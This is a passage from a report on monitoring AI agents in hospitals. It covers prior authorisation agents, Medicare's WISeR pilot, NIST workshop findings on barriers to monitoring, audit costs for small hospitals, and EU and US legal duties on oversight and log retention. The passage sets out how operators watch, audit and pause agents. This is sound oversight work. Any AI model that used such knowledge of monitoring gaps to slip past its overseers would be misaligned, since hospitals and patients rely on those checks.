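If the hospital isn't told about a model change in advance, it can't run a replay first and has to rely on its audits, which could take two to three weeks to reveal any harm. A small hospital may have too little bargaining power to get these terms alone, so it could negotiate through a purchasing group.

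Medicare's experience shows why customers should also keep their own records. In its WISeR pilot, AI vendors review prior authorisation requests in six states and receive part of the savings from denials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI may have been designed to pass doubtful cases to a person, so those 22 were not necessarily errors, but nobody could check without a record of both decisions. In the first three months, Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

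### What surveys and workshops show

Surveys that measure how many hospitals monitor their agents are hard to find. ONC's 79% figure for evaluation or monitoring covers predictive AI, not agents, and comes from a survey in which ONC is a partner. Imprivata, which paid for the newer survey of security and AI officials, benefits if hospitals worry about uncontrolled agents. In *Healthcare's agentic AI boom is outpacing governance*, Hughes (2026) reports an Imprivata executive's warning that agents without proper guardrails could endanger patients. The warning is reasonable, but neither survey shows how many hospitals check whether their agents' actions were right.

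NIST's workshops give a better idea of why monitoring is difficult. Rao and colleagues recorded these barriers, among others:

- **Fragmented logs.** Different parts of a system keep separate records. Delays between them can make it impossible to capture what every agent was doing at one moment.
- **Scarce staff.** Organisations struggle to hire experts or train existing employees. One participant warned that a lack of expertise could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence."
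- **Cost.** Long agent tasks are expensive to evaluate, and some organisations may avoid monitoring for that reason.
- **Weak incentives.** Vendors have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and companies gain little by reporting their own incidents.
- **Little sharing of incidents.** Participants were unsure where to report bad model behaviour. Incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage, and privacy promises to customers can prevent a vendor from sharing logs.

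A hospital can deal with fragmented logs through its contracts and a shared trace store. It can do much less about incentives, because the hospital that reports a fault bears the embarrassment while others get most of the benefit. The evidence for these barriers comes from participants' views and published papers, and it doesn't show how often each barrier stops an organisation from monitoring.

### What a small hospital can afford

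Smaller hospitals can reasonably object that monitoring costs too much. The number of audits needed to detect a change depends mainly on the error rate, so a hospital that sends fewer requests can't reduce its audits in proportion.

Suppose a small hospital's agent sends 40 requests a day, saving clerks ten hours a day. The hospital would need to audit 20 requests a day to detect within 20 days that the error rate had doubled. Those audits would take 3.3 hours a day, or a third of the time saved. At 400 requests a day, the same 20 audits would take about 3% of the 100 hours saved.

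An unmonitored agent should have narrower authority, which costs little at low volumes. If a careful approval takes five minutes, a clerk can approve all 40 daily requests in 3.3 hours, the same time as the audit, and can stop errors before they reach the insurer. The audit takes less time only above 40 requests a day. Clerks will still miss some errors, and requests may wait over a weekend. Still, a small hospital that can't pay for an audit has little reason to let its agent submit requests without approval.

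The choice is harder if the hospital can't spare a clerk for approval either. It could limit the agent to drafting, but patients might then wait weeks for someone to send the drafts. An agent with a 2% error rate could well do less harm than that backlog. The hospital should then let the agent submit only routine requests and keep the controls that take few staff hours, such as narrow permissions, fixed checks before sending, a daily count of denials and a tested way to pause. If the hospital can't manage even those controls, it shouldn't use the agent to submit anything.

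### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor each system according to the vendor's instructions. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep each system's automatic logs for at least six months.

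These duties don't apply yet. An amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules but kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. The rules were postponed partly because standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards.

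The Act applies to systems that make decisions as well as those that advise, but it may not apply to the prior authorisation agent. Annex III lists emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for health care services. An agent that only prepares a hospital's requests probably falls outside both categories.

Even where the duties apply, they depend partly on the vendor. If the vendor's instructions are poor, a hospital that follows them will monitor poorly. The hospital is also required to keep only the logs under its control. IAPP adds that mid-sized companies often can't prove that their retention policies cover a particular AI system.

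### Legal duties in the United States

The US has no equivalent federal law on monitoring AI, so a hospital must follow several narrower rules. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, whether a person or an agent is responsible for it. But the rule protects data, so an agent could send eight wrong requests a day even if the access logs were perfect.

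The Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance on decision support explains when software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition in the underlying law is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An agent that changed a drug dose without anyone reading its proposal would probably not qualify, because nobody could carry out that review. A separate exemption for administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools, probably covers the prior authorisation agent, even though that agent can delay treatment by a week.

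Another federal rule, HTI-5, removes a duty that was also written for advisory systems, along with the related requirement for risk management. Since January 2025, the duty has required developers of certified health records to describe their predictive tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists the intended use, the known risks and the nature of the training data among the required details. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its main effective date as 28 December, so the duty still applies in early December.

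ONC removed the descriptions partly because clinicians rarely opened them. Nonalgorithmic replies that their real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, and advises hospitals to demand the same information in contracts. That is good advice, but the descriptions were never enough for agents because they didn't cover which records an agent could change. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, also sets a goal of connections that "move beyond read-only interactions". More outside software may soon be able to write to patient records, just as hospitals lose a standard source of information about predictive tools.

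State laws add duties that often depend on whether a person reviews the output. California requires AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information to include a notice and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider has read the message. A hospital that stops having providers read these messages therefore takes on the notice requirement as well as a new risk. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, which assumes that the AI is advising them. Another California law allows only licensed professionals to deny insurance claims based on medical necessity, and requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically. This review requirement is closer to a monitoring duty than most US rules are.

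### How long to keep the records

HIPAA requires hospitals to keep certain security documentation for six years, but it doesn't clearly apply that period to every raw log. State rules on medical records and time limits for lawsuits may require longer retention. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for an error that an insurer finds in an audit a year later.

Six years is a sensible starting point for how long to keep traces from agents that act. Storage cost is a poor reason to choose a shorter period, because at under three gigabytes a year for each agent, six years of traces for 100 agents would take up less than two terabytes. The hospital also has to check that its software keeps traces that long, because a platform's default may be 30 days.
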